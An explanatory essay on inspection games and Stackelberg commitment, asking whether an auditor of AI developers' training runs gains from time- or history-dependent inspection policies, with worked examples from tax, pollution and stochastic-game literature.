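# Must an optimal inspection policy for AI developers be non-stationary?

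## What do a committed inspection policy and a best-responding developer mean?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a party that must follow a rule but would gain by breaking it, and an inspector with too few inspections to check everything. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish such games from quality control, where faults are accidental and nobody tries to hide them.

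Suppose an AI developer carries out one large training run every quarter. A rule requires it to halt each run at set points and test the model for dangerous abilities, but skipping the tests would save time and money. An auditor, which may be a regulator or an independent evaluator, can inspect some runs but not all. Before the first run, the auditor publishes how it will choose which runs to inspect and binds itself to that policy. The developer studies the policy and then does whatever benefits it most. Should the auditor announce the same chance of inspection for every run, or should the chance depend on the date, the number of inspections left, or the results of earlier inspections?

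Models of this kind began with arms control. Dresher's 1962 RAND memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as assembly-line products under a limit on military production or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler let the inspector announce a randomised plan and commit to it. Economists and engineers later applied the models to tax audits, pollution control and nuclear safeguards. From the 2000s, computer scientists used the same idea of a defender who commits first to plan security patrols. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes ARMOR, which places checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which assigns air marshals to flights. Proposals to use such games for AI oversight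 are more recent.

### A single run

The developer's payoffs are simple, and Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, use the same ones:

| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0 | 0 |
| Developer violates | −c | 1 |

The penalty c is measured in units of the gain from an uninspected violation. If skipping the tests saves $10 million and getting caught costs $30 million, c is 3. The table relies on two unstated assumptions, that an inspection always uncovers a violation in the run it covers and that it uncovers nothing about earlier runs.

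Solan and Zhao's inspector loses 1 for every violation, caught or not, because a fine may not repair the damage (they have illegal pollution in mind). Inspections are scarce, so the auditor also wants to use as few as it can. It aims to deter violations, and a caught violation counts as a failure of the regime, though a smaller one than an undetected violation.

Suppose the auditor announces that it will inspect with probability p. The developer's payoff is 0 if it complies. If it violates, it gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses c with probability p, for an expected payoff of 1 − p(1 + c). With c = 3, that is 0.2 when p is 0.2, and −0.2 when p is 0.3. The expected payoff changes sign at p = 1/(1 + c), the *deterrence threshold*, which is 0.25 in this example.

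Game theorists call the auditor the *leader*, because it moves first, and the developer the *follower*. The follower's *best response* is its most profitable plan given the announced policy. *Commitment* means that the leader announces the whole policy in advance and cannot depart from it afterwards. The leader announces the probability of an inspection but not the outcome. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes a "roulette wheel" whose odds anyone can verify and which decides in each period whether an inspection takes place. The developer knows the odds but has to choose before it knows the outcome.

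Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a follower who has seen the leader's policy can best-respond without knowing what the leader wants. The leader, however, does need to know what the follower wants, because an auditor that does not know c cannot tell where the threshold lies.

The developer in the example is indifferent when the inspection probability is exactly one quarter. An auditor who wants to deter violations with as few inspections as possible would choose this probability, because any lower one invites a violation and any higher one adds unnecessary inspections. But if the indifferent developer violated, the auditor would have no best policy, because 0.251 would deter, 0.2501 would deter with fewer inspections, and so on. The usual remedy is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader (here the auditor) picks its best commitment on the assumption that the follower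 best-responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that set their output before their rivals. Von Stengel defends the assumption by arguing that the leader could always induce the choice it prefers by raising the probability slightly.

That defence works for the value of the game, but it is weaker as advice. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) fixes the follower's payoffs, draws the leader's at random, and proves that with probability one any optimal commitment that randomises is unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. The leader can move slightly away from the unstable point and lose almost nothing, but if it stays too close, a follower that is a little careless about its own payoff can do the leader a lot of harm. An auditor should therefore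 announce somewhat more inspection than the threshold, and uncertainty about c will usually determine how much more. If c might be 2 rather than 3, the threshold might be one third rather than one quarter. An auditor already at full capacity cannot add that margin, and it cannot assume that ties between the follower's best responses are rare. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) calls them "a fundamentally recurring situation" in security games.

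Breaking ties in the leader's favour need not mean compliance, either. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes an inspector who gains 1 by catching a violator, loses 2 by missing one, and loses 1 by inspecting someone who complied. A violator gains 2 if uninspected and loses 1 if inspected, and so is indifferent between violating and complying when the inspection probability is two thirds. At that probability, the inspector prefers violation, which is worth 0 to it, to compliance, which is worth −2/3. An auditor funded by its fines could end up in this position, which is a good reason to give it Solan and Zhao's payoffs instead.

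If the auditor announced no policy, the two sides would choose simultaneously and neither could settle on one action. An auditor that expected compliance would not inspect, and a developer that expected no inspection would violate. Kolokoltsov and colleagues show that both then randomise, so some violations occur. In von Stengel's model, an inspector that can commit to a policy inspects with the same probability as one that cannot, but the inspected party complies as long as inspections remain.

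### Many runs

The developer adds up its payoffs over a series of runs, but counts later ones for less. The *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff of 1 on the next run is worth today. With δ = 0.9, earning 1 on every run for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Solan and Zhao mention another reading, in which the game ends at a random time. With δ = 0.9, each run then has a one-in-ten chance of being the last. A player's *continuation value* is what it expects to earn from the next run onward.

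A best response is now a plan for the whole series of runs, and an inspection probability that is too low for a single run may be high enough. With c = 3 and δ = 0.9 as before, suppose the auditor inspects the present run with probability 0.2, which is below the threshold, and commits to inspecting every later run if it catches a violation. A developer caught violating will then comply from that point on and earn 0. A developer that passes an inspection is treated more leniently, which gives it a continuation value of w. Without an inspection, the auditor learns nothing, so the developer's future is the same whether it complied or not. Violating therefore brings an expected gain of 0.2 now and a 0.2 probability of losing w, which is an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × w today. The developer complies if w is at least about 1.11. Solan and Zhao's general condition, for an inspection probability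 p, is that w must be at least (1 − p − cp)/(pδ).

Complying earns the developer 0 on every run, so w can exceed 0 only if the auditor lets the developer gain from some later violation. The auditor can use the promise of gentler treatment later to induce compliance today, but this means allowing some violations later.

### Three kinds of policy

In a *stationary policy*, the inspection probability depends only on the current *state*, which is the set of facts the policy may use, such as the stage of the run or the number of inspections left. Inspecting every run with probability 0.25 is stationary. Inspecting with probability 0.1 early in a run and 0.4 late in it is also stationary if the state includes the stage of the run.

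Under a *time-dependent policy*, the probability of inspection changes with the date or the time since the last inspection. For example, an auditor might inspect every fourth-quarter run and no others.

A *history-dependent policy* makes the probability of inspection depend on what earlier inspections found. Solan and Zhao describe one example, a tax-audit scheme that Landsberger and Meilijson proposed in 1982. In this scheme, a taxpayer who passes an audit moves into a group with a low audit probability, and one who fails moves into a group with a high one.

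Mathematicians define these terms a little differently. *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games* (2016) defines a history-dependent strategy as any rule that may use the past, a Markovian strategy as one that uses only the state and the date, and a stationary strategy as a Markovian one that ignores the date. Each class contains the next, so a theorem about "history-dependent" strategies in that literature usually covers the other two.

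A stationary policy usually produces irregular inspections, although people often take "stationary" to mean "regular". The auditor that inspects each quarterly run with probability one quarter and the auditor that comes every fourth quarter both make one inspection a year on average. The random policy is stationary because the probability is the same for every run, but its *realised schedule*, the list of dates on which inspections actually fall, is irregular. There is about a 32% chance that a given year passes with no inspection, and a one-in-sixteen chance that any two given consecutive runs are both inspected. The annual visit produces a perfectly regular schedule, but that policy is non-stationary because the chance of inspection depends on the quarter.

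The difference that matters to the developer is the *hazard rate*, the chance of an inspection in the next instant (here, the next quarterly run) given that none has happened since the last one. Under the random policy this chance is one quarter on every run, however long ago the last visit was, so the policy is stationary even though its dates are irregular. The annual visit is time-dependent despite its regular dates, because the chance is zero for three runs and one for the fourth. With c = 3, the random policy is just enough to deter every violation, given the favourable tie-break. The annual visit deters only one in four with the same number of inspections.

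### Stationary in which state?

Whether a policy is stationary depends on what the state includes, and the mathematics doesn't restrict that. If the state includes the quarter of the year, the annual visit becomes the rule "inspect with probability one in state Q4, and otherwise with probability zero". That rule depends only on the current state, so it is stationary. The tax-audit scheme is also stationary if the state records which group a taxpayer is in. According to Solan and Zhao, Joseph Greenberg's 1984 improvement consisted of adding one more state, in which audits are certain and which a taxpayer can never leave.

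Every history-dependent policy is stationary in a large enough state. A policy is a rule that takes the record of everything the auditor has seen so far and returns an inspection probability. If the state is that record, the inspection probability depends only on the current state. After each run, the auditor adds one line to the record, which gives the next state.

If the state is the full record, the number of possible states grows quickly. Each run adds one of three entries: no inspection, an inspection that found compliance, or an inspection that found a violation. After twelve quarterly runs there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible records. That is too many for an auditor to publish a separate probability for each, or for a developer to work out a best response from such a list. The interesting results are therefore about how little of the record a policy needs to use.

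Some policies need to track very little. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a fixed number of periods, and the policy depends only on how many of each are left. With three periods, one inspection, and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector inspects with probability one quarter in the first period and, if the inspection is still unused, one third in the second. The policy is stationary as a function of the two numbers, though it would look time-dependent to someone who tracked only the calendar, because the probability rises. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied a regulator that inspects firms for quality. They found that the best policy for keeping the firms at full effort needs only two lists, one of recently inspected firms and one of the rest, which face inspection at random.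 At the other extreme, Solan and Zhao's optimal scheme for two agents who compete for lenient treatment has infinitely many states. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, similarly classify a leader's policies by how many past rounds the leader may remember: none (the stationary case), a finite number, or all of them.

The state can include only facts the auditor has, so a policy cannot react to violations that went unnoticed, even if that would be useful. Von Stengel's two numbers are enough for an inspector who doesn't know whether earlier violations succeeded, but only because the payoffs in that model make the best inspection probability the same either way. He also proves that, within his class of games, this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it.

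The claim that inspection "must be non-stationary" is thus incomplete without a definition of the state. For training runs, a natural choice is the stage of the run and the number of inspections left, since both describe the present and an auditor would have to track them anyway. The claim then means that an auditor does better by also using the date, the time since its last visit, or its past findings.

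## When is a constant inspection probability enough?

In the simplest repeated game, the auditor gains nothing by basing inspections on the date, the time since its last visit or its past findings. The game has one developer, which complies or violates on each run. If the auditor catches a violation, the developer pays the fine c and faces no other penalty. The auditor wants compliance on every run with as few inspections as possible. The deterrence threshold for a single run, 1/(1 + c), also holds in an endless series of runs.

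Suppose that some policy keeps the developer compliant forever. The developer then earns 0 on every run, so its continuation value is always 0. If the inspection probability p fell below 1/(1 + c) on any run, the developer could gain 1 − p(1 + c), which is positive, by violating on that run and complying on all the others. The auditor could not take this gain back later, because a compliant developer earns 0 however often the auditor inspects it. A policy that secures full compliance must therefore set p to at least 1/(1 + c) on every run, and the one that inspects least sets p to exactly 1/(1 + c) every time.

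The threshold applies to the probability that the developer faces just before each run, so a correct yearly average is not enough. With c = 3, the threshold is one quarter. Suppose the auditor inspects just one of the year's four runs, chosen at random. Before the year starts, each run has a one-in-four chance of inspection. But if the auditor inspects the first run, the developer knows that the other three won't be inspected and violates on all of them. Inspecting each run independently with probability one quarter requires the same number of inspections on average, and the developer faces a one-in-four chance before every run, whatever happened earlier.

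The inspection rate needed for full compliance depends on the fine. If skipping the tests saves $10 million and getting caught costs $7 million rather than $30 million, c falls from 3 to 0.7 and the auditor must inspect 59% of the runs rather than 25%. A huge fine would make inspections almost unnecessary, but Solan and Zhao treat the fine as given because the law often caps it and a huge fine does great harm to an innocent person who receives it.

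### When the developer has more to lose than the fine

A developer may also hold a licence or a government contract that it would lose if the auditor caught it violating. Call this its good standing, and let V be what the standing is worth at the start of the next run, again in units of the gain from one uninspected violation. With probability 1 − p, a violation goes uninspected and brings 1. With probability p, the developer pays c now and loses V from the next run on, which is a loss of δV today. Complying pays at least as well if 1 − p is no more than p(c + δV), which gives a new threshold:

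p ≥ 1/(1 + c + δV)

With c = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.588 when V is 0 and 0.161 when V is 5. A benefit of only 0.5 per run is enough to give a V of 5 if it lasts for ever.

The auditor now needs to remember only whether it has ever caught the developer. It inspects with probability 0.161 until the first catch, then must return to 0.588 because the developer has no standing left to lose. A developer that best-responds is never caught, so it faces the same probability on every run. The policy is history-dependent, but it becomes stationary if the state includes the developer's standing.

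Inspections that also cover earlier runs lower the threshold too. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes a 1993 laboratory study by Alm and colleagues in which catching a tax evader triggered guaranteed audits of either past or future years. Compliance was lower when the extra audits covered future years, because people could cheat until the first audit and then report honestly for the next two periods, whereas they could not change what they had reported in past years.

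The effect can be large. Suppose that every inspection uncovers all violations since the last one, and that for each of them the developer gives back its gain and pays c. The developer then keeps the gain from a violation only until the next inspection, and the violation's expected cost is (1 + c)p/(1 − δ(1 − p)). This is at least the gain of 1 when p ≥ (1 − δ)/(1 + c − δ). In the example, the required probability falls from 0.588 to 0.125. Cason and Gangadharan warn that regulators often cannot check past behavior, since they cannot go back and measure last year's emissions. An auditor of training runs would need records that the developer could not alter.

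### Two developers and one inspection

So far the auditor could inspect as often as it needed to. In Solan and Zhao's model, there are two developers and the auditor can inspect at most one of them per period. Here a period is a quarter, and each developer carries out one run per quarter.

If c is greater than 1, the threshold is below one half, so the auditor can toss a fair coin each quarter to decide whom to inspect, and both developers comply. If c is less than 1, the threshold is above one half, and no fixed pair of probabilities deters both. With c = 0.7, the auditor would need 2 × 0.588 = 1.18 inspections a quarter to deter both, but it has only one. The best it can do with fixed probabilities is to inspect one developer with probability 0.588, which deters it, and the other with the remaining 0.412. The second developer then violates every quarter. With δ = 0.9, those violations add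 up to 10 *discounted violations*, the measure that Solan and Zhao's auditor tries to minimise.

Even a small amount of good standing would solve this problem. A fair coin deters both developers if 1/(1 + c + δV) is at most one half, which in the example requires V to be at least one third. The standing would need to be worth only about 0.03 per run, or $330,000 if skipping the tests saves $10 million. The arrangement is a little fragile. If the auditor did catch one developer, it would have to inspect that developer with probability 0.588 from then on, and the remaining 0.412 would deter the other only if its V were at least 0.81.

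Without such an outside stake, no policy can deter both developers forever, no matter how much of the past it uses. Solan and Zhao prove this by contradiction. If a policy did deter both, each developer would earn exactly 0. In the first quarter, the auditor inspects at least one of them with probability one half or less. That developer could violate once and comply from then on, for an expected gain of at least 1 − (1 + c)/2. With c = 0.7 this is 0.15, which is more than 0, so the policy does not deter that developer. The same argument applies at any later date, so there is never a point after which both will comply for good.

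A small extension of the proof gives a lower bound on violations under any policy. A developer that faces inspection probability p in the first quarter can secure a payoff of 1 − (1 + c)p by violating only in that quarter. The two developers' inspection probabilities add up to at most 1, so together they can secure at least 2 − (1 + c), or 1 − c. Each violation gives a developer at most 1 and always adds 1 to the auditor's loss, so every policy leads to at least 1 − c discounted violations. In the example, this lower bound is 0.3, while fixed probabilities lead to 10, so other policies might do much better.

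### Leniency as a reward

If developers have no standing to lose, the auditor can create some by promising gentler treatment to those that pass an inspection, but this means allowing some violations later.

Landsberger and Meilijson (1982), in *Incentive generating state dependent penalty system*, proposed the first scheme of this kind, in which the result of a taxpayer's last audit determines whether they are in a lenient group or a strict one. According to Solan and Zhao, when taxpayers best-respond, those in the lenient group cheat and those in the strict group comply, so every audit moves someone to the other group. The tax authority chooses the two audit probabilities to keep the lenient group small but attractive enough that those in the strict group comply.

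For two developers who share one inspection a quarter, this achieves very little. If both start in the strict group and the auditor treats them alike, the best version of the scheme for c = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 inspects with probability 0.5 in the strict group and 0.41 in the lenient one, and results in about 9.8 discounted violations. The formula for good standing shows why. A developer caught violating in the strict group stays there, with the same chance as before of moving to the lenient group. It loses only the difference in value between the two groups, which here is one third, just enough to bring the threshold down to 0.5.

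Joseph Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) added a third group, which is permanently audited. A taxpayer caught cheating in the lenient group moves back to the middle group, and one caught cheating in the middle group moves to the third group for good. Nobody who best-responds ever enters the third group, but the threat of it makes a violation in the middle group much worse for the taxpayer, who stands to lose the whole value of future leniency. In Solan and Zhao's version for two developers, a place in the lenient group is worth about 2.7. Setting V to 2.7 in the formula gives a threshold of 0.24, which is the probability with which their auditor inspects the middle group.

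The auditor inspects the lenient group slightly more often, with probability 0.29. The group is lenient in its consequences, since a developer caught there pays the fine and returns to the middle group, where it can earn its way back. Inspections send violators from the lenient group back to a group where they comply, but they do not stop violations in the lenient group itself. More inspections there would make a place in the lenient group less valuable, so the middle group would need more inspections too. The scheme therefore never uses more than 0.59 inspections a quarter, although the auditor has one available.

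Greenberg proved that if taxpayers are patient enough, the authority can make evasion as rare as it likes, however few audits it can carry out. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, even a tiny chance of permanent punishment outweighs any gain from cheating today. This does not conflict with Solan and Zhao's impossibility result, because the rate of violations can come as close to zero as the authority wants without reaching it. But δ = 0.9 is well short of the patience Greenberg had in mind. Solan and Zhao calculate that the best three-group scheme then results in 7.456 discounted violations, only a quarter fewer than with fixed probabilities.

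*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) applied the two-group idea to pollution, where firms seemed to comply much of the time even though inspections were rare and fines were low. In the model, an agency wants to reach a given compliance rate as cheaply as possible, with a cap on the fine. It moves any firm it catches violating in the lenient group to the strict group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group returns to the lenient group with some fixed probability.

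In Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, complying costs a firm 200 a period. In the strict group, the chance of an inspection is 0.5 and the fine is 300, so the expected fine is 150, and a firm that considered only the current period would violate. Suppose that a firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, where the chance of an inspection is 0.2 and the fine is 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm that complies whenever it is in the strict group faces total discounted costs of about 880 from the time it enters that group, compared with 1,500 if it always violates. If the chance of return is only 10%, complying costs about 1,740, so the firm does better to violate. Economists call it *leverage* when an agency obtains compliance from firms whose expected fine is lower than the cost of complying.

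A firm that complies only in the strict group spends about 31% of its time there, and the agency inspects it in about 29% of periods. If the agency instead inspected it with that same probability in every period and fined it 300 for each violation found, the expected fine for violating would be 88, and the firm would never comply. Leverage therefore produces some compliance from the same number of inspections, but the firm still violates more than two thirds of the time.

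With the 90% chance of return, the theory predicts that the 114 students who played firms would always comply in the strict group and never in the lenient one. They complied 63% and 11% of the time, respectively. Higher compliance costs and a lower chance of return did lead to more violations, but gradually, without the sudden jump that the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan explain the results with a model in which people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always. An auditor that relied on leverage would therefore need to make compliance clearly better than violation, because developers who were almost indifferent would often violate.

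Harrington's scheme also depends on the agency knowing firms' compliance costs. Raymond (1999) showed that the results need not hold when firms differ and the agency is unsure of their costs. In the experiment, a 90% chance of return is enough for a firm whose compliance cost is 200, but an agency that does not know the cost cannot tell whether it is offering too little leniency or too much.

*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of the pollution puzzle, in which an agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. This may suit an AI auditor better. If a developer is subject to several rules, the auditor could be lenient about late paperwork only if the developer has a clean record in safety testing. The developer would then risk losing that leniency by skipping tests, and the auditor would not have to overlook any skipped tests to create this incentive.

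### The best possible scheme

These schemes all fix a small number of groups in advance and then adjust the probabilities. Solan and Zhao look for the best policy without restricting its form. Their auditor keeps an account of tokens for each developer, which can be read as the developer's continuation value, its expected gain from violations the auditor will later allow.

In the example with c = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, each developer starts with a balance of 0.18, and the auditor inspects each with probability one half. By the condition given earlier, w ≥ (1 − p − cp)/(pδ), a developer then complies only if it can expect at least 0.33 after passing an inspection. So if the auditor inspects developer A and finds that A has complied, it raises A's balance to 0.33 and cuts B's to 0.08.

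A now has more to lose, so in the second quarter the auditor can inspect it with a lower probability, about 0.46, and B with 0.54. If the auditor inspects A again, A's balance becomes 0.54 and B's becomes 0.015. If it inspects A a third time, A has 0.75, B has nothing, and the first phase is over. Any inspection of B during this phase would have raised B's balance and lowered A's. Both developers comply throughout the phase, which resembles a tournament that a developer wins by the luck of being inspected more often.

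In the second phase, the auditor inspects B with probability 0.588 every quarter, and B always complies without a reward. The remaining probability, 0.412, goes to A. Once the auditor has inspected A again and found it compliant, a repeating cycle begins. For a fixed number of quarters, the auditor keeps inspecting A with probability 0.412, and A complies. In the last quarter of the cycle, the auditor does not inspect A, and A violates and gains 1. Solan and Zhao's equations imply a cycle of just over eight quarters in the example, so A gets one unpunished violation about every two years. If the auditor catches either developer violating, it inspects that developer every quarter from then on, and the developer loses any reward it was waiting for.

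B loses its tokens even though it has done nothing wrong, because promising to reward a developer that the auditor did not inspect would give it no reason to comply. It would get the same reward whether it complied or violated. The auditor therefore gets the most deterrence by promising rewards only to developers that pass an inspection.

The auditor also deters more violations with a reward by postponing it. If it let A violate in the first quarter, it would immediately suffer a full violation, which is a greater loss than the whole scheme causes, and A would have no reason to comply to earn a reward it had already received. If the reward comes later, A risks losing it in every quarter until then, so one tolerated violation deters A in all of those quarters. The auditor does not inspect A at all in the reward quarter, because A will violate anyway and even a small chance of inspection would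 make the reward less valuable, so that it would keep A compliant for fewer quarters.

The scheme results in 0.36 discounted violations. The table compares it with the alternatives for c = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. The long-run rates follow from the same equations and include both developers' violations without discounting.

| Policy | Discounted violations | Violations per quarter in the long run |
|---|---|---|
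| Fixed probabilities, 0.588 and 0.412 | 10 | 1 |
| Two groups | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| Three groups, one of them permanent | 7.456 | 0.9 |
| Solan and Zhao's optimal scheme | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The optimal scheme is about 28 times better than fixed probabilities when measured by discounted violations, and about eight times better when measured by the long-run rate. The two figures differ because the scheme delays violations, and Solan and Zhao's auditor counts a violation eight quarters away as only 0.43 of a violation today. An auditor of AI developers might not want to discount at all, since later models may be more dangerous, and it would then care more about the last column. Under the scheme, it would also have to accept a scheduled violation every two years, which may be unacceptable for some training runs.

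The figures 7.456 and 0.36 come from Solan and Zhao's 2017 working paper, a draft in which one step of a proof is still marked "Formal proof?". The 0.36 is still somewhat credible because it lies just above 0.3, which no policy can beat. The published version, *Dynamic monitoring under resource constraints* (Solan and Zhao, 2021), describes an optimal scheme of the same form. The agents first compete in a tournament, which the one monitored more often wins. The winner is then monitored less and violates more in the long run.

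The tokens also require each developer to keep track of the other's inspections. With two developers and one inspection every quarter, a developer that receives no visit can infer that the other was inspected. With three developers, it could not tell which of the others the auditor had visited. Solan and Zhao (2023), in *When (not) to publicize inspection results*, study agents who see only their own inspections but have reason to care about everyone else's.

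Permanent punishment is the part of the scheme that depends most on perfect inspections. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, every firm in Greenberg's scheme eventually ends up in the permanent group, and the agency must then inspect them all every period. Solan and Zhao's scheme has the same weakness. If one inspection in twenty wrongly reported a violation, an auditor making one inspection a quarter would permanently punish a compliant developer after about five years on average.

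The auditor would then have to spend its only inspection on that developer every quarter, and the other developer could violate freely, which would result in 10 discounted violations from that point on. A milder punishment would deter just as well. If the auditor inspects the punished developer with probability 0.588 forever, that developer still earns nothing, and the remaining 0.412 is enough to run the reward cycle for the other developer. The total is then about 0.64 discounted violations. An auditor that expected to make mistakes, or doubted that it would carry out the harsher threat, should announce the milder one.

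## What do stochastic Stackelberg games show about stationary policies?

Solan and Zhao's scheme beats fixed probabilities because the auditor treats each developer according to what earlier inspections found. In their model every quarter is like the one before, but a training run goes through stages and an auditor uses up its supply of inspections. *Stochastic Stackelberg games* can represent both, so they give a more general test of whether a leader gains by basing its policy on more than the current state.

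A stochastic Stackelberg game has a finite set of states. In each period, both players see the current state and choose an action. The state and the two actions determine each player's payoff and the probability of moving to each possible next state. Each player's total payoff is the discounted sum of their payoffs across periods, and the leader and the follower may have different discount factors. The leader commits to a policy before the first period, and the follower best-responds, breaking ties in the leader's favour.

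For a run of ten stages and a budget of three inspections, the state could be the stage and the number of inspections left. A stationary policy is then a list of at most 30 inspection probabilities, one for each combination of stage and nonzero number of inspections left. An unrestricted policy may use the whole history, including both players' past actions.

### A theorem and its correction

In a *Nash equilibrium*, nobody commits and each player best-responds to the other. Every discounted stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, so it is possible to find one without searching through policies that use the past. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) claimed that when the leader commits to a policy, some stationary policy is always as good for the leader as any other. Earlier work on security patrols had assumed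 this without proof.

The first step of Vorobeychik and Singh's argument is correct. If the leader's policy is stationary, the follower faces a *Markov decision process*, a one-player planning problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Such a problem always has an optimal plan that is stationary and does not randomise. They then took the leader's best stationary policy and argued that if both players will follow their stationary policies from the next period on, the leader cannot do better than to follow its own in this period too. Repeating this step for earlier and earlier periods would show that no policy, stationary or not, does better.

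The backward step fails because it evaluates the leader's action using only the payoffs from that period onward. Under commitment, the follower knows in advance what the leader will do in period 10 and takes that into account in period 1. So an action that gains the leader nothing in period 10 may still be worth announcing.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer found a counterexample, and the paper's *Corrected Version* labels the claim "Theorem 1 (FALSE)". According to the corrected abstract, stationary policies do not suffice "except in several very special cases". The old claim is still on the conference's abstract page and in the ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, so anyone who looks up only the abstract will probably find the wrong result.

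The proof also assumed that one policy could be the leader's best from every state. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) gives a two-state example in which this fails. The leader earns 1 in each period that the follower stays in its current state. If the leader is lenient, the follower gains a little by moving. If the leader is strict, the follower suffers a loss and has to move. To keep the follower in state 1, the leader must be lenient there and strict in state 2, so that moving leads to a loss. Keeping it in state 2 requires the reverse. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy designed for either state is worth 10 to the leader if the game starts in that state and 9 if it starts in the other. An auditor can still find a best stationary policy for a known starting state, but it might want a different one later.

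### Conitzer's counterexample

The counterexample has three states that always occur in the same order, and it can be read as a training run followed by a decision about a penalty. Only the developer's action matters in state 1, the training run, and only the auditor's action matters in state 2, the penalty decision. The game ends in state 3, with no further gains or losses for either player.

| State | Action | Auditor's payoff | Developer's payoff |
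|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the run | Developer skips the tests | −M | ε |
| 1: the run | Developer does the tests | 0 | 0 |
| 2: the penalty decision | Auditor withdraws the licence | 0 | −M |
| 2: the penalty decision | Auditor leaves the licence alone | 0 | 0 |

Here ε is a small gain and M is a very large loss. We set ε = 1 and M = 100, and give both players a discount factor of 0.9.

A stationary policy must withdraw with the same probability q in state 2, whatever happened in state 1. The developer expects 1 − 90q if it skips the tests and −90q if it does them, so skipping is better by 1 for every value of q. Raising q lowers the developer's payoff but doesn't change its behavior, so the developer skips the tests and the auditor loses 100.

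Suppose instead that the auditor commits to withdrawing the licence if the developer skipped the tests and leaving it in place otherwise. The developer then gets 1 − 90 = −89 from skipping and 0 from complying. It complies, so the auditor never withdraws the licence and gets a payoff of 0. The auditor's payoffs under the two policies differ by M, which can be arbitrarily large, so the best stationary policy can be arbitrarily bad.

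Changing the penalty with the date would not help, because the game is in state 2 only in the second period. Knowing the state therefore means knowing the date, so a stationary policy can do anything a time-dependent one can. The improvement comes entirely from reacting to what the developer did.

Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, turned the counterexample into a longer test game called Match, in which the leader can impose a penalty or restart the game. They compared an algorithm that uses the full history with one that uses only the current state. With one or two periods, the leader loses 1,000 under either algorithm. From three periods on, the leader loses nothing when using the full history, but when using only the current state it loses 1,000 over three periods, 2,000 over six and 5,000 over fifteen.

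### What the auditor has to know

In Vorobeychik and Singh's model, the history includes both players' actions, so Conitzer's auditor automatically learns whether the developer skipped the tests. Dibangoye and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which neither player sees the other's action unless the state records it. If the three-state game followed that rule, the auditor would not know in state 2 whether to withdraw the licence, and even an unrestricted policy would lose 100.

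An auditor of training runs is somewhere in between, since it learns what the developer did only when it inspects. Suppose it inspects each run with probability p and withdraws the licence only if it finds skipped tests. This is the case of good standing from the previous section, with V = 100. With c = 0.7, the threshold 1/(1 + c + δV) is about 0.011, so inspecting roughly one run in ninety is enough. History-dependence makes each inspection a stronger deterrent, but some inspections are still needed, because without them the auditor would never find a reason to withdraw the licence. An auditor whose inspections miss some violations needs to inspect more often.

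The auditor's policy, like any history-dependent policy, becomes stationary if the state is enlarged to include the relevant history. Here, splitting state 2 into "tests skipped" and "tests done" is enough, because the auditor can then withdraw the licence in one and not in the other. Vorobeychik and Singh suggest the same approach for patrols in which an attack takes several periods, with the state recording the defender's last few moves rather than just its present position.

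A full record soon has too many states to be practical, but a much shorter one is often enough. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) describes the leader's best payoff as a function of the current state and a single number, the follower's continuation value. In Conitzer's game, the auditor would promise the developer a continuation value of 0 if it does the tests and −100 if it skips them. Any value below about −1.11 would deter skipping just as well. Solan and Zhao's tokens are a record of this kind. However, a continuation value can be any of infinitely many numbers, so the set of states may no longer be finite.

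### Where the current state is enough

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley proved in the 1950s that if the two players also share a discount factor, both have optimal stationary policies, a result that *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) restates. Committing to a policy first doesn't change the outcome. The proof uses successive approximation, which starts with any guess at what each state is worth, solves the one-period game in each state using those guesses as continuation values, and repeats with the answers as the new guesses. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that this method also works when one player announces its policy first. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds.

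Stationary policies also suffice in *team games*, where both players have the same payoffs and the same discount factor. To prove this, Vorobeychik and Singh treat the two players as one person who chooses both actions. That person faces a Markov decision process, so some stationary plan is optimal. The leader commits to its part of the plan, and the follower can do no better than follow the rest, because any change that raised the follower's payoff would also raise the leader's, and the plan would not have been optimal.

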